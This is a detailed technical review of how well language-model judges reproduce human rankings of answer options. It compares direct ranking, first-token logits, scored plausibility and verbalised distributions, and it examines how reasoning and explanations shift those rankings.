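Even after the best possible temperature scaling, the lower places in a ranking can remain wrong. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 instruction-tuned models with people taking real exams. They used 1,053 four-option questions from American school tests and reading tests for English learners, and knew how many test takers had chosen each option.

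They averaged the first-token probabilities over four shifted orders of the options, then fitted a temperature for each model and each group of questions. Because they fitted the temperatures on the same answers they used to test the models, the results are a best case.

A simple baseline gave the correct answer the same fixed probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong options. Larger models were closer to the test takers than smaller ones, but only a few very large models did significantly better than the baseline, and only on the easiest reading tests for learners.

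Säuberli and colleagues conclude that the models don't accurately predict which wrong answers attract people. The baseline treats all the wrong options as equal, so a model that ordered them well should have had an advantage. But the baseline has the answer key, so the models may have scored lower partly because they got questions wrong. Exam takers choose wrong answers because they lack knowledge, whereas annotators who disagree about "proud" and "relieved" may all have good reasons. So the lower places in a ranking could be easier to predict on commonsense questions than on exams.

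Asking a model to choose one option many times and counting its answers can substitute for token probabilities, but it yields almost no ranking when nearly every reply names the same option. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. At a sampling temperature of 0.2, all 300 replies named O'Hare in Chicago. At 1.0, 97% named O'Hare and the rest named Midway, also in Chicago.

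Verbalised distributions covered about 35 destinations. Huang and colleagues attribute that number to a single reply, but their main experiment found 19 destinations in the first reply for Indianapolis and 32 across twenty replies, so the 35 may also be a combined count. Even 19 is far more than the two, O'Hare and Midway, that came up in 300 single choices. A ranking based on those choices would tie every other airport for last place.

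The study made no comparison with real travellers, so it does not show whether a wide distribution is accurate. The most probable destinations were fairly stable from one reply to the next, while the less probable ones varied more. Different models often disagreed even about first place. Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters named the same top destination for only 30% of the traveller profiles, so at most one of the two can be right about each of the others.

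### Ranking by a verbalised distribution

Sorting the stated probabilities gives a fourth way to rank answer options. For Ash's question, shares of 55% for "proud", 30% for "relieved" and 15% for "accomplished" would reproduce the human order. Like direct ranking, this takes one prompt and needs only text output, but it also shows how far apart the options are and allows ties. The prompt can also specify whether the probability is the chance that an option is correct or the share of people who would choose it, a choice that first-token logits don't offer.

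When a model writes probabilities for all the options in one prompt, the order of the options can influence the result. Some models write probabilities that don't add up to 1, or add extra text that software can't read. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) reports both wrong totals and extra text. Dividing the probabilities by their total makes them add up to 1 without changing the ranking.

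Repeated round numbers harm a ranking more because they create ties. In one of their examples, a model labels the emotion in a sentence about feeling "quite sad" and gives sadness 0.8, surprise 0, and joy, love, anger and fear 0.05 each. Four of the six labels tie, including joy and fear, even though those two aren't equally plausible. The model seems to have chosen one label and split the remainder equally among four others.

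Stated probabilities can also be too high or too low, depending on the model. On film reviews, those from Mixtral needed a temperature of 1.39 and those from Claude 3 Sonnet one of 0.64. To apply a temperature, the researcher first has to take the logarithm of each probability, which recovers the logits up to a constant. The calculation then simplifies to

new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Putting the probabilities into softmax as if they were logits flattens them. Stated values of 0.99 and 0.01 would become 0.73 and 0.27, and with six options no probability could be higher than 0.35. With the correct formula and a temperature of 2, the emotion example becomes 0.5 for sadness and 0.125 for each of the four tied labels, while surprise stays at 0. Temperature scaling reduced Mixtral's ECE on this set of emotions from 16.9% to 4.9%, but tied labels stay tied at every temperature.

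Averaging several replies, with the options in a different order each time, could break some of these ties. None of the studies of verbalised distributions measured how well the resulting order agrees with a human ranking of the same options, and Chen and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

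## The three methods compared on the same questions

Direct ranking, first-token logits and scored plausibility all have known weaknesses. To find out which method comes closest to human rankings, we have to compare them on the same questions with the same models. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues published what appears to be the only comparison of all three against human rankings.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a judge model ranks answers more like people do when it also reads explanations taken from another model's reasoning. The comparison of the three methods comes from their baseline, for which the judge ranked the answers without explanations using each method.

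### How the comparison worked

The questions were the 500 sentence pairs of VariErr NLI and 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. The human rankings come from votes for VariErr NLI and from ratings for the other two.

The judges were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.2. Each judge ranked the answer options for every question with every method in three runs, and Chen and colleagues averaged the ranks before computing Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. One run takes 4,000 prompts per judge: 750 for direct ranking, 750 for logits and 2,500 for scoring.

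Chen and colleagues intended logits for the inference labels and scoring for the two commonsense datasets because each method resembles the way people annotated the data.

### The results

These are the values of tau when the judges read no explanations. The highest value in each row is in bold.

| Dataset and judge | Direct ranking | First-token logits | Scored plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr NLI, Qwen | **0.50** | 0.46 | 0.32 |
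| VariErr NLI, Llama | 0.41 | **0.43** | 0.08 |
| VariErr NLI, Mistral | **0.48** | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Social IQa, Qwen | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.66** |
| Social IQa, Llama | 0.42 | **0.49** | 0.44 |
| Social IQa, Mistral | 0.06 | **0.50** | 0.47 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen | 0.54 | 0.45 | **0.60** |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama | **0.48** | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral | 0.30 | 0.38 | **0.40** |

Without ties, a tau of 0.50 means the judge put three quarters of the option pairs in the human order. Most values are near or below 0.50, so even a good combination of judge and method gets many pairs wrong. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the human rankings, which no method could overcome.

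Each method has the highest tau in three of the nine rows. The mean tau over all nine is 0.45 for logits, 0.42 for direct ranking and 0.41 for scoring. The same method also has the highest Spearman's rho in every row except the last, where logits are slightly ahead of scoring (0.447 to 0.442).

Chen and colleagues draw two conclusions from their results, but neither fits the table well. The first, which they repeated in a conference talk in November 2025, is that the ranking method should ideally match the way people annotated the dataset. The second is that direct ranking is "stable and competitive" across all datasets and judges.

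### Does it help to match the method to the annotation?

If matching determined which method did best, logits would do best on the inference labels and scoring on the two commonsense datasets. This prediction holds in four of the nine rows by tau and three by rho. Picking a method at random for each row would be correct in three rows on average.

Direct ranking causes part of this poor result. It doesn't match how any of the datasets were annotated, because no annotator wrote out an order, yet it comes first twice on the inference labels and once on CommonsenseQA. The claim holds up better if we consider only how far scoring is ahead of logits. The differences in this table use unrounded values.

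| Judge | VariErr NLI | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.14 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Llama | −0.35 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Mistral | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

For every judge, scoring compares more favorably with logits on both commonsense datasets than on the inference labels. This is the study's best evidence for matching. But scoring beats logits on Social IQa for only one of the three judges, even though people rated those answers on the same scale the judges used.

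Using logits for the inference labels and scoring for the rest raises the average tau over the nine rows slightly, from 0.449 with logits throughout to 0.475. Almost all of that gain comes from Qwen.

Chen and colleagues' box plots make the case for matching look stronger because each box combines results with and without explanations, and the full results list 21 conditions with explanations for every one without. On Social IQa, Mistral's tau was higher with scoring than with logits in 20 of the 21 conditions with explanations, but not in the condition without them, which is the relevant one for anyone using the methods on plain questions. For Llama, even the pooled results don't support the claim, since its tau on Social IQa was higher with logits than with scoring in 19 of all 22 conditions.

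### Is direct ranking reliable everywhere?

Without explanations, tau varies least for logits (0.37 to 0.55), more for direct ranking (0.06 to 0.55) and most for scoring (0.08 to 0.66). If "stable" means that a method never fails badly, the word fits logits better than direct ranking.

The low value of 0.06 is for Mistral on Social IQa and means that Mistral put about 53% of the pairs in the human order, hardly better than chance. This failure is almost invisible in the pooled plots. Mistral's direct rankings on Social IQa have a median rho of 0.55 over all 22 conditions, but the value without explanations is 0.11.

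Mistral's logits reached 0.50 and its scores 0.47 on the same questions, so the model had information about the answers, and its poor direct rankings must come from how it wrote the list or how the software read it. Replies that name only the top choice can't fully explain the result, because if those choices were as good as Mistral's logits suggest, the average would still be well above 0.

A more plausible explanation is that Mistral copied the order of the list. A judge that always answered "A B C" would average about 0 on Social IQa, where the letters have no fixed meaning. On the inference questions, the same answer would always rank entailment first, neutral second and contradiction third, which could agree with people fairly often, and Mistral scored 0.48 there. But its 0.30 on CommonsenseQA doesn't fit pure copying, so at most it copied some of the time. Reading its replies or shuffling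 the options would show whether it did.

Without that row, direct ranking has the highest average of the three methods (0.46, against 0.44 for logits and 0.40 for scoring). It may well be a good default for a judge that can handle the format. A researcher would first have to check on a sample that the judge can, since Mistral's results on the inference labels gave no sign that it would fail on Social IQa.

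### Why matching could help

There are several reasons to expect a matched method to do better, and they make different predictions.

Asking people to choose one answer can give a different result from asking them to rate the answers. In the data from Palta and colleagues, the answer with the highest average rating was also the most popular choice from the full list in 77.9% of Social IQa questions and 77.2% of CommonsenseQA questions. Some of the gap arises because each option had only five ratings. Still, if a model perfectly predicted which answer people choose, its top answer would often differ from the highest-rated one.

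Models change their answers between the two tasks even more. The next table shows how often the same answer came first in both, for people and for some of the models that Palta and colleagues tested.

| | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.0% | 69.4% |
| Yi 34B | 73.9% | 64.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.1% | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5% | 56.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.3% | 22.7% |

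The smallest Llama model was barely more consistent than chance, which is 33% with three options and 20% with five. Each option got a single whole-number rating, so ties probably lower the models' consistency figures. The stronger models were still much more consistent than the weak ones, so the choice of method may matter less for the stronger models. The judges in the three-way comparison are close in size to the least consistent of these models.

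Whether the judge sees the options together or one at a time could matter as much as the task it is given. The inference annotators saw all three labels, as the judge does in direct ranking and the logit method. The people who rated commonsense answers saw one at a time, as the judge does in scoring. If this difference explained the results, scoring should lose to both other methods on the inference labels and beat both on the commonsense datasets. It loses all six comparisons on the inference labels and wins nine of the twelve on the commonsense datasets. This explanation fits the table better than the one based on tasks, partly because it is consistent with direct ranking doing well on the inference labels.

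Ties are another possible advantage, since a judge's ratings can tie where people's averages do. Matching a tie can raise rho, but not the uncorrected tau that Chen and colleagues define. Suppose people's ratings put "proud" first and tie "relieved" with "accomplished". A judge that gives the same ranking gets a tau of 0.67, and so does a judge that puts "proud" first but ranks one of the tied options above the other. If tied options share their average rank, Chen and colleagues' formula for rho gives 1 for the first judge and 0.875 for the second.

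### Why "neutral" is hard to rate

Scoring clearly does worst on the inference labels. One possible reason is a mismatch with the annotation format. Another is that the rating question makes less sense for these labels.

In the example of the woman with headphones, 93 of 100 annotators chose "neutral" for the statement that she is listening to music. A judge that rates "entailment" on a scale from "impossible" to "very likely" might well give that label a 4, since she probably is listening to music. But "neutral" covers statements that are likely but not certain. The scale's wording can lead the judge to rate how likely the statement is instead of how well the label fits.

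The labels also exclude each other, unlike answers such as "proud" and "relieved", which can both be very likely. If a statement definitely follows from a text, it can't also be undetermined or false, so a judge that is sure of one label should rate the other two "impossible", which ties them for last place. In the human ranking, people who disagree with the majority determine second place, and there is no obvious way to represent their disagreement by rating each label separately.

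The scoring prompt also gives the model less information than the other two. The prompts for direct ranking and logits say that the statement may be "true (entailment), undetermined (neutral), or false (contradiction)", while the scoring prompt contains only the name of one label, without its meaning or the alternatives. A small model may not treat "neutral" as a technical term here. Llama's tau of 0.08 could be due to the missing definition as much as to anything about ratings, and adding the definition to the prompt would be an easy test.

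### How much the figures can bear

Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can roughly estimate how large a difference chance could produce. Suppose tau has a standard deviation across questions of 0.6 for three options and 0.4 for five, and two methods' results on the same question correlate at 0.5. The mean tau of two equally good methods would then differ by less than about 0.05 on the 500 inference pairs, 0.07 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on Social IQa in 95% of samples.

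By that standard, scoring is worse than logits on the inference labels for all three judges. On the commonsense datasets, scoring has an advantage clearly larger than chance only with Qwen on CommonsenseQA (0.14). Its advantage with Qwen on Social IQa (0.11) is borderline, and the four differences for Llama and Mistral are too small to favor either method. The evidence that ratings suit rated datasets therefore comes mostly from one judge. Running each prompt three times doesn't reduce the uncertainty, which comes from the small number of questions.

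At least one of the published figures must be wrong. For Llama's ratings on CommonsenseQA without explanations, the mean absolute error (the average distance from the human rating) is reported as 1.179 and the root mean squared error as 1.172. The mean absolute error can never be larger than the root mean squared error when both are calculated from the same ratings. The mistake is in the results for ratings, not the rank correlations, but it is another reason not to draw conclusions from small differences.

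Tau values from different datasets are also hard to compare. On the inference labels, a judge can get a positive tau without reading the sentences by always giving the order most common among people, but no fixed order of letters would achieve that on Social IQa. The results don't include the score of the best fixed order, so we can't tell how much of the 0.40 to 0.50 that direct ranking and logits reach on the inference labels comes from understanding the sentence pairs.

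Some human rankings are also noisier than others, which affects every method's score. Comparing the gap between two methods reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because noise also shrinks the gap.

Chen and colleagues don't report shuffling the options, and option order could affect direct ranking and logits but not scoring. On the inference labels, entailment is always option A, so some of the advantage of direct ranking and logits over scoring could come from an order bias that happens to match the human rankings.

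### Stronger models and later studies

The judges are small models from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. No published study seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on a stronger model. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since three runs take only 12,000 short prompts. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues' own follow-up, instead examines how reasoning affects a model's match with human label distributions.

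There is some evidence that more capable models give scores closer to people's. Palta and colleagues gave models ten solved examples and compared the models' plausibility ratings with human ratings. GPT-4's ratings had a Pearson correlation with the human averages of 0.71 on Social IQa and 0.78 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.39 and 0.68 for Mistral 7B. These correlations pool the options from all questions, so they don't measure how well a model orders the options within a single question. There are no matching figures for direct ranking or first-token logits.

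*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) comes closest to a later comparison. It obtained plausibility scores for candidate answers in three ways: scoring one answer per prompt, comparing two answers at a time and combining the results with a Bradley-Terry model, and scoring all the answers in a single reply. Scoring them all in a single reply worked best. The study used 250 questions from each of its datasets, because comparing pairs on the full datasets would have taken about 3.2 million prompts.

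That result favours joint presentation, but it doesn't apply directly to this comparison. The study aimed to estimate question difficulty, and scores can be useful for that without matching the order people would give. In the single reply, the model also wrote the candidate answers, whereas a judge ranks options supplied by someone else. None of the study's three scoring methods uses first-token logits.

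Most other work on the idea of matching counts against a simple rule. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways of predicting how annotators split over a label, in 120 settings, with everything else held the same. In one, the model chose a label many times and the researchers counted its choices, which resembles how votes arise. In the other, the model wrote out the whole distribution, which no annotator does. The written distributions predicted the disagreement significantly better, while counting choices predicted the majority label better.

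So the matched method did better only for first place. The lower places in a ranking depend on the people outside the majority, and for those this result suggests that the unmatched method is better. However, the study measured distributions rather than orders, so it doesn't establish how the two methods would rank the labels.

The survey experiments by Meister and colleagues had a similar result. People had chosen one answer to each question, yet the models' verbalised distributions came closer to the survey results than the probabilities of the answer letters did. When Kauf and colleagues worded their prompts much like the questions people had answered, sentence log-probabilities were still the more consistent measure. A model can fail at a task for reasons that don't apply to people, and giving it the same task as people doesn't remove those reasons.

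### Separating the annotation format from the task

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, people voted on the inference labels but rated the answers to the commonsense questions. The two sets of questions also differ in subject matter, kind of options and quality of the human rankings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the annotation format. That would require two human rankings of the same questions, one from votes and one from ratings.

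The two human rankings already exist for the 250 questions from Palta and colleagues. The researcher would have a judge rank each question's options by logits and by scoring, then compare each order with each human ranking, which gives four values of tau. The next table contains two invented sets of results.

| | Logits, votes | Scoring, votes | Logits, ratings | Scoring, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
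| Format matters | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Scoring suits these questions | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For the commonsense questions, Chen and colleagues measured only the values in the last two columns, which are the same in both rows. The rows differ in how well the judge's rankings match the votes. In the top row, logits are 0.10 ahead of scoring on votes and 0.10 behind on ratings, so the effect of the format is 0.20. In the bottom row, scoring is 0.10 ahead of logits on both, so the effect is 0.

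The existing votes are too few to rank every option, since with five or ten votes per question, several options often get none and tie for last place. Collecting fifty votes for each Social IQa question would require 6,250 votes in total. More questions would also help. If the effect of the format varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.8, an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.10 requires about 500 questions.

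The votes and ratings also differ in two respects, because the voters chose from the full list and the raters rated a single option without seeing the others. A third group could rate every option with the whole list in view. The difference comes from choosing instead of rating if their ranking resembles that of the other raters, and from seeing the alternatives if it resembles the votes. Judges can do the same three tasks. A fourth group could write out a complete order, which would give direct ranking its first human reference from people doing the same task.

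People have voted on the inference pairs but not rated the labels, so those ratings would need to be collected. Five ratings for each of the three labels on 500 pairs come to 7,500. Palta and colleagues paid $1,052 for about 6,500 judgements, so the ratings might cost around $1,200, or more if the sentences take longer to read. If scoring still agrees least with people's ratings, the rating question is probably the cause. If scoring then agrees about as well as the other methods, the annotation format caused its low agreement with the votes.

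Ivanova and colleagues provide a partial template for such a study. In their tests of basic world knowledge, people and language models did two tasks with the same items. They rated how plausible a sentence was in a context from 1 to 5, and they chose which of two contexts suited a sentence better. Equal ratings got half credit, the same as guessing would earn on average, so ties gave neither task an advantage. Their items involve only two contexts, so the design would need extending to rank three or more options.

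Whichever human data are used, each judge should see the options in several orders, and its scoring prompt should define the inference labels. Researchers can easily add confidence intervals by drawing a thousand new samples from the questions, each the same size as the original set and allowing repeats, and recalculating the differences between methods for each sample. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Chen and colleagues could do this with their existing rankings, without running any model again.

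## How reasoning and explanations change the ranking

The judge models in the three-way comparison answered without reasoning first. A reasoning model usually settles on an option in its chain of reasoning, before it reaches the answer letter. In the example about Ash, DeepSeek R1's reasoning ends by naming "accomplished" (B) as the best answer. B is then the obvious next letter, so the ranking from the logits at that point mostly reflects the model repeating its own conclusion. Logits read before any reasoning give a ranking based on the model's first impression of the options.

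Kraisingkorn and colleagues compared two ways of reading the probability of "YES" from their models of shoppers' behaviour: immediately, or after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning. For one model, 87% of the probabilities after reasoning were below 0.02 or above 0.98, while the immediate ones were spread smoothly. The immediate probabilities also ranked the shoppers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, with an AUC up to 0.145 higher. Empty or neutral reasoning blocks made almost no difference, so the effect came from what the models wrote. Models trained to write such explanations often left out the most informative fact, such as how often the shopper had used coupons before.

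### Before and after reasoning

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen and colleagues, January 2026) applied both readings to answer options. It tested seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters on the three parts of ChaosNLI: MNLI, SNLI and a set of stories with two possible explanations each. The table gives the MNLI results, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence measured from the hundred human votes.

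| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Divergence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 68.8% → 64.4% | 0.093 → 0.080 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 66.6% → 68.9% | 0.082 → 0.077 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 73.4% → 67.2% | 0.080 → 0.072 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.4% → 60.9% | 0.088 → 0.082 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 67.0% → 64.0% | 0.082 → 0.077 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 70.5% → 61.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43.7% → 67.2% | 0.095 → 0.077 |

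After reasoning, accuracy fell for five of the seven models on MNLI but rose for all of them on SNLI and the stories. Divergence from people's votes fell in 19 of the 21 model-dataset pairs, and both exceptions involved Seed. A model can therefore pick the right label less often after reasoning and still move closer to people's votes on average.

Reasoning brought the models only slightly closer to the human votes on MNLI. Before reasoning, they were about as far from the votes as an even split over the three labels, which has a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.30, or a divergence of about 0.09. The paper gives the formula for the distance, but its figures only make sense as divergences. Read as distances, they would put the models about as close to the votes as a second group of a hundred people.

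### The effect of the formula

The models stay close to an even split partly because Chen and colleagues divide each letter's logit by the sum of the three. The logits are typically above 10, so the shares are rarely far from a third. Chen and colleagues avoid softmax because they say division preserves the entropy of the original logits, meaning how spread out they are. But logits have no entropy until a formula converts them to probabilities.

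Whether reasoning seems to help can depend on the formula. Suppose people's votes split 60, 30 and 10, and reasoning changes a model's logits from 20, 18 and 15 to 30, 18 and 15.

| Formula | Before | After | Divergence from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the sum | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.036 → 0.018 |
| Softmax | 0.88, 0.12, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.059 → 0.164 |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | 0.41, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.66, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.026 → 0.008 |

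The model moves closer to people with division but further away with ordinary softmax, because it then becomes almost certain. Chen and colleagues repeated one analysis with softmax, but only at a temperature of 10, and did not report whether divergence still fell. Accuracy and Spearman's rho are the same under all three formulas.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* avoids the problem by using verbalised distributions and repeated answers instead of logits. On items that closely divided the annotators, models trained to reason towards verifiable answers came closer than ordinary chat models to the share of annotators choosing each label in only 18% of comparisons. But asking the ordinary models to reason step by step brought them closer in 70% of comparisons. The harm may therefore come from training on problems with a single right answer rather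 than from writing out reasons. The labels were yes or no, so the study can't show how reasoning affects the lower places in a ranking.

### One model's reasoning in another model

Chen and colleagues also gave each model's reasoning to all seven models, producing 49 combinations, each with an average accuracy, divergence and rho. They then used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in these scores came from the answering model and how much from the reasoning text.

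An invented example with two models and four accuracy scores shows the calculation:

| | Reasoning from X | Reasoning from Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X answers | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Y answers | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.655 |

1. Subtract the overall average from each score, square the results and add them up. The total is 0.0083.
2. Do the same with the column averages, counting each one twice because it covers two scores. This gives 0.0081 for the reasoning text.
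3. Do the same with the row averages, which gives 0.0001 for the answering model.
4. Divide both by the total. The text accounts for about 98% of the variance and the model for 1%. The remaining 1% is the residual, which includes any effect of particular pairings.

These are the real shares after complete reasoning:

| | Answering model | Reasoning text | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
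| MNLI, divergence | 83.3% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| MNLI, rho | 71.1% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| SNLI, accuracy | 0.2% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| SNLI, divergence | 67.7% | 22.2% | 10.1% |
| SNLI, rho | 81.7% | 3.3% | 15.0% |

When given the same reasoning text, all seven models had almost the same accuracy, but their rho depended mainly on which model was answering. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer, while the model's existing preferences determine how it orders and weighs the rest.

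The analysis doesn't support that conclusion, because the shares describe only how much the scores differ from each other. If every reasoning text raised every model's rho by 0.2, the text's share would be zero, even though reasoning had brought all the rankings much closer to people's. The 13% on MNLI means that it matters little whose reasoning the model reads, but reasoning itself could still have a large effect on the ranking. Two texts could also lead to quite different rankings, and this would not show up as a difference in the analysis if the rankings agreed with people equally well on average.

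The seven texts were also unlikely to produce large differences in rho, because they led to similar top answers. The text explains nearly all the variance in accuracy, but that variance is small. With their own reasoning, the models' accuracies ranged from 60.9% to 68.9% on MNLI and only from 75.0% to 77.8% on SNLI, where the text explains the smallest share of the variance in rho.

Rho is also coarse when there are only three labels. Once the text fixes the top answer, only the order of the other two can vary, so the claim about lower places depends on a single pair of labels per item. The stories have only two options, which makes rho equivalent to accuracy, and the text accounts for 99.4% of both. CommonsenseQA would be a better test because it has five options.

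### The last sentences of the reasoning

To find when the reasoning text becomes the main influence on the answer, Chen and colleagues cut each chain of reasoning into ten parts and asked for an answer after each one. On MNLI, the text explained 4% of the variance in accuracy after five parts, 38% after eight, 65% after nine and 99.5% after all ten. It never explained more than 17% of the variance in rho.

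They attribute the jump to the conclusion, since the reasoning usually ends with a statement such as "Therefore, A is correct." They did not test this by removing the conclusion, which would be easy to do. Removing it might also be a better way to get a ranking from a reasoning model, if the letters' logits then reflected the arguments for each option rather than the conclusion. The earlier reasoning seems to contain some information about disagreement. Kamath and colleagues found that Gemini 3 reasoned at greater length about events on which people's ratings varied more (a rho of 0.50).

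Models sometimes take sides even after working through the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four recent models checked claims that had evidence both for and against them. They chose a side on 21% to 48% of these claims, even though "conflicting" was a permitted verdict. Breaking the claim into parts before giving a verdict helped three of the four models, but corrected only about half of the errors.

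### Giving the judge another model's reasons

A judge model can also read reasons written by another model, as in the main experiment of the May 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. The three-way comparison used that study's results without explanations. R1 first reasons about the question, then lists the sentences in its reasoning that support or oppose each option. DeepSeek V3, the model on which R1 is based, puts the list into a fixed format. The lists sometimes paraphrase the reasoning or add to it, so a separate program splits the original reasoning into clauses and replaces each listed statement with the most similar clause. On ten inference questions, this replacement raised the lists' similarity to a human annotator's lists from 0.68 to 0.81.

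The judge then ranks the options with these statements in its prompt. The table gives Kendall's tau for direct ranking.

| Dataset and judge | No statements | Supporting only | Opposing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr NLI, Qwen | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| VariErr NLI, Llama | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| VariErr NLI, Mistral | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Social IQa, Qwen | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Social IQa, Llama | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
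| Social IQa, Mistral | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Supporting statements raised tau in every row, though barely for Mistral on the inference labels. Opposing statements made little difference on those labels. On Social IQa, they helped two judges, but less than supporting statements did, and made Llama's ranking worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that R1 tends to reject options vaguely but supports them explicitly.

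The jump in Mistral's tau from 0.06 to 0.67 probably has little to do with the quality of the reasons, because every kind of explanation tested, including the opposing statements, raised it to at least 0.32. Almost any additional text seems to have reduced whatever problem Mistral had when ranking the options alone.

The supporting statements may help the other judges by revealing how R1 itself would rank the options. R1 probably gives more and stronger reasons for the options it would rank highly, and its conclusion counts as support for one of them. Since R1 is far larger than the judges, a judge could improve its ranking just by following R1's.

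Another condition in the study supports this interpretation. Chen and colleagues asked R1 to explain each option in a separate prompt, as if that option were the best answer. Each explanation argues for its own option, so together they reveal much less about which one R1 prefers. The next table shows the scored plausibility results on Social IQa for both kinds of explanation.

| Judge | No explanation | R1 argues for every option | Support extracted from R1's reasoning |
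|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Arguing for every option lowered tau for all three judges, while the extracted statements raised it. Finding out how much the judges gain beyond R1's opinion would require having R1 rank the options too and comparing the rankings. In Ash's case, following R1 would make the ranking worse, because R1 chose the option that people ranked last.

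Explanations from people had an even larger effect on the inference labels, raising Qwen's direct-ranking tau from 0.50 to 0.74. But VariErr NLI annotators wrote these explanations to argue for the labels they had chosen. The same annotators' votes form part of the human ranking, so the prompt contained some of the answer. On Social IQa, people had left only a few vague comments, and Qwen's tau fell from 0.55 to 0.40.

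Small judges can also be too easily persuaded. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge another model's answers to factual questions. Only 35.6% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% when given the answers alone and 93.6% when also given the reasoning behind them. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose only from 51.8% to 56.8%. The judges in the explanation experiment are about the size of Qwen3-8B, so they may also accept weak reasons if R1's explanations sound confident.

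### How people respond to the same arguments

Reading arguments also changes people's ratings, though not always in the same direction as models' ratings. *Arguments that Alter Minds* used 100 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA that already had human ratings. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the official answer, and did the same for one wrong option. People gave 3,000 new ratings after reading one or both arguments, and 17 models gave 13,600 ratings with and without the arguments. The table shows the average change on Social IQa, in points on the five-point scale.

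| | Argument for: official answer | Argument for: wrong option | Argument against: official answer | Argument against: wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| Other models | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 |

Arguments against an option lowered both people's and models' ratings of it. Arguments for the official answer raised the models' ratings but lowered people's, and the same happened on CommonsenseQA. The study suggests that when GPT-4o argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people may infer that it is at most plausible and begin to doubt it. This explanation is untested. The ratings without arguments also came from an earlier group of people, so a difference between the groups could account for part of the drop.

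The arguments also brought the ratings of good and bad options closer together. Without them, people rated the official answer on Social IQa 1.76 points above the wrong option. The gap shrank to 1.03 points when both options came with a supporting argument, and to 0.87 when both came with an opposing one. Smaller gaps are easier to reverse, which may be why judges did worse when R1 argued for every option.

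Arguments against an option moved the official answer's rating by more than a point, yet opposing statements from R1's reasoning did little to improve the judges' rankings. These findings are compatible because GPT-4o wrote its arguments to persuade, while R1 produced its statements in the course of working out an answer. A large shift in ratings also doesn't necessarily improve the ranking.

In the explanation experiment, the judges read R1's statements but the people who gave the human rankings did not. That comparison is fair if the explanations are just a tool for predicting what people think unaided. It can't show whether a judge weighs the options as people do, because people might also have changed their rankings after reading the statements. To test that, researchers need to compare the judge with people who read the same statements.

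*Arguments that Alter Minds* provides such ratings for only two options per question, too few for a complete ranking. If five people rated each of the three options on 125 Social IQa questions, with R1's supporting statements in view, they would produce 1,875 ratings. These would cost around $625 at that study's rate of about $1,000 for 3,000 ratings.
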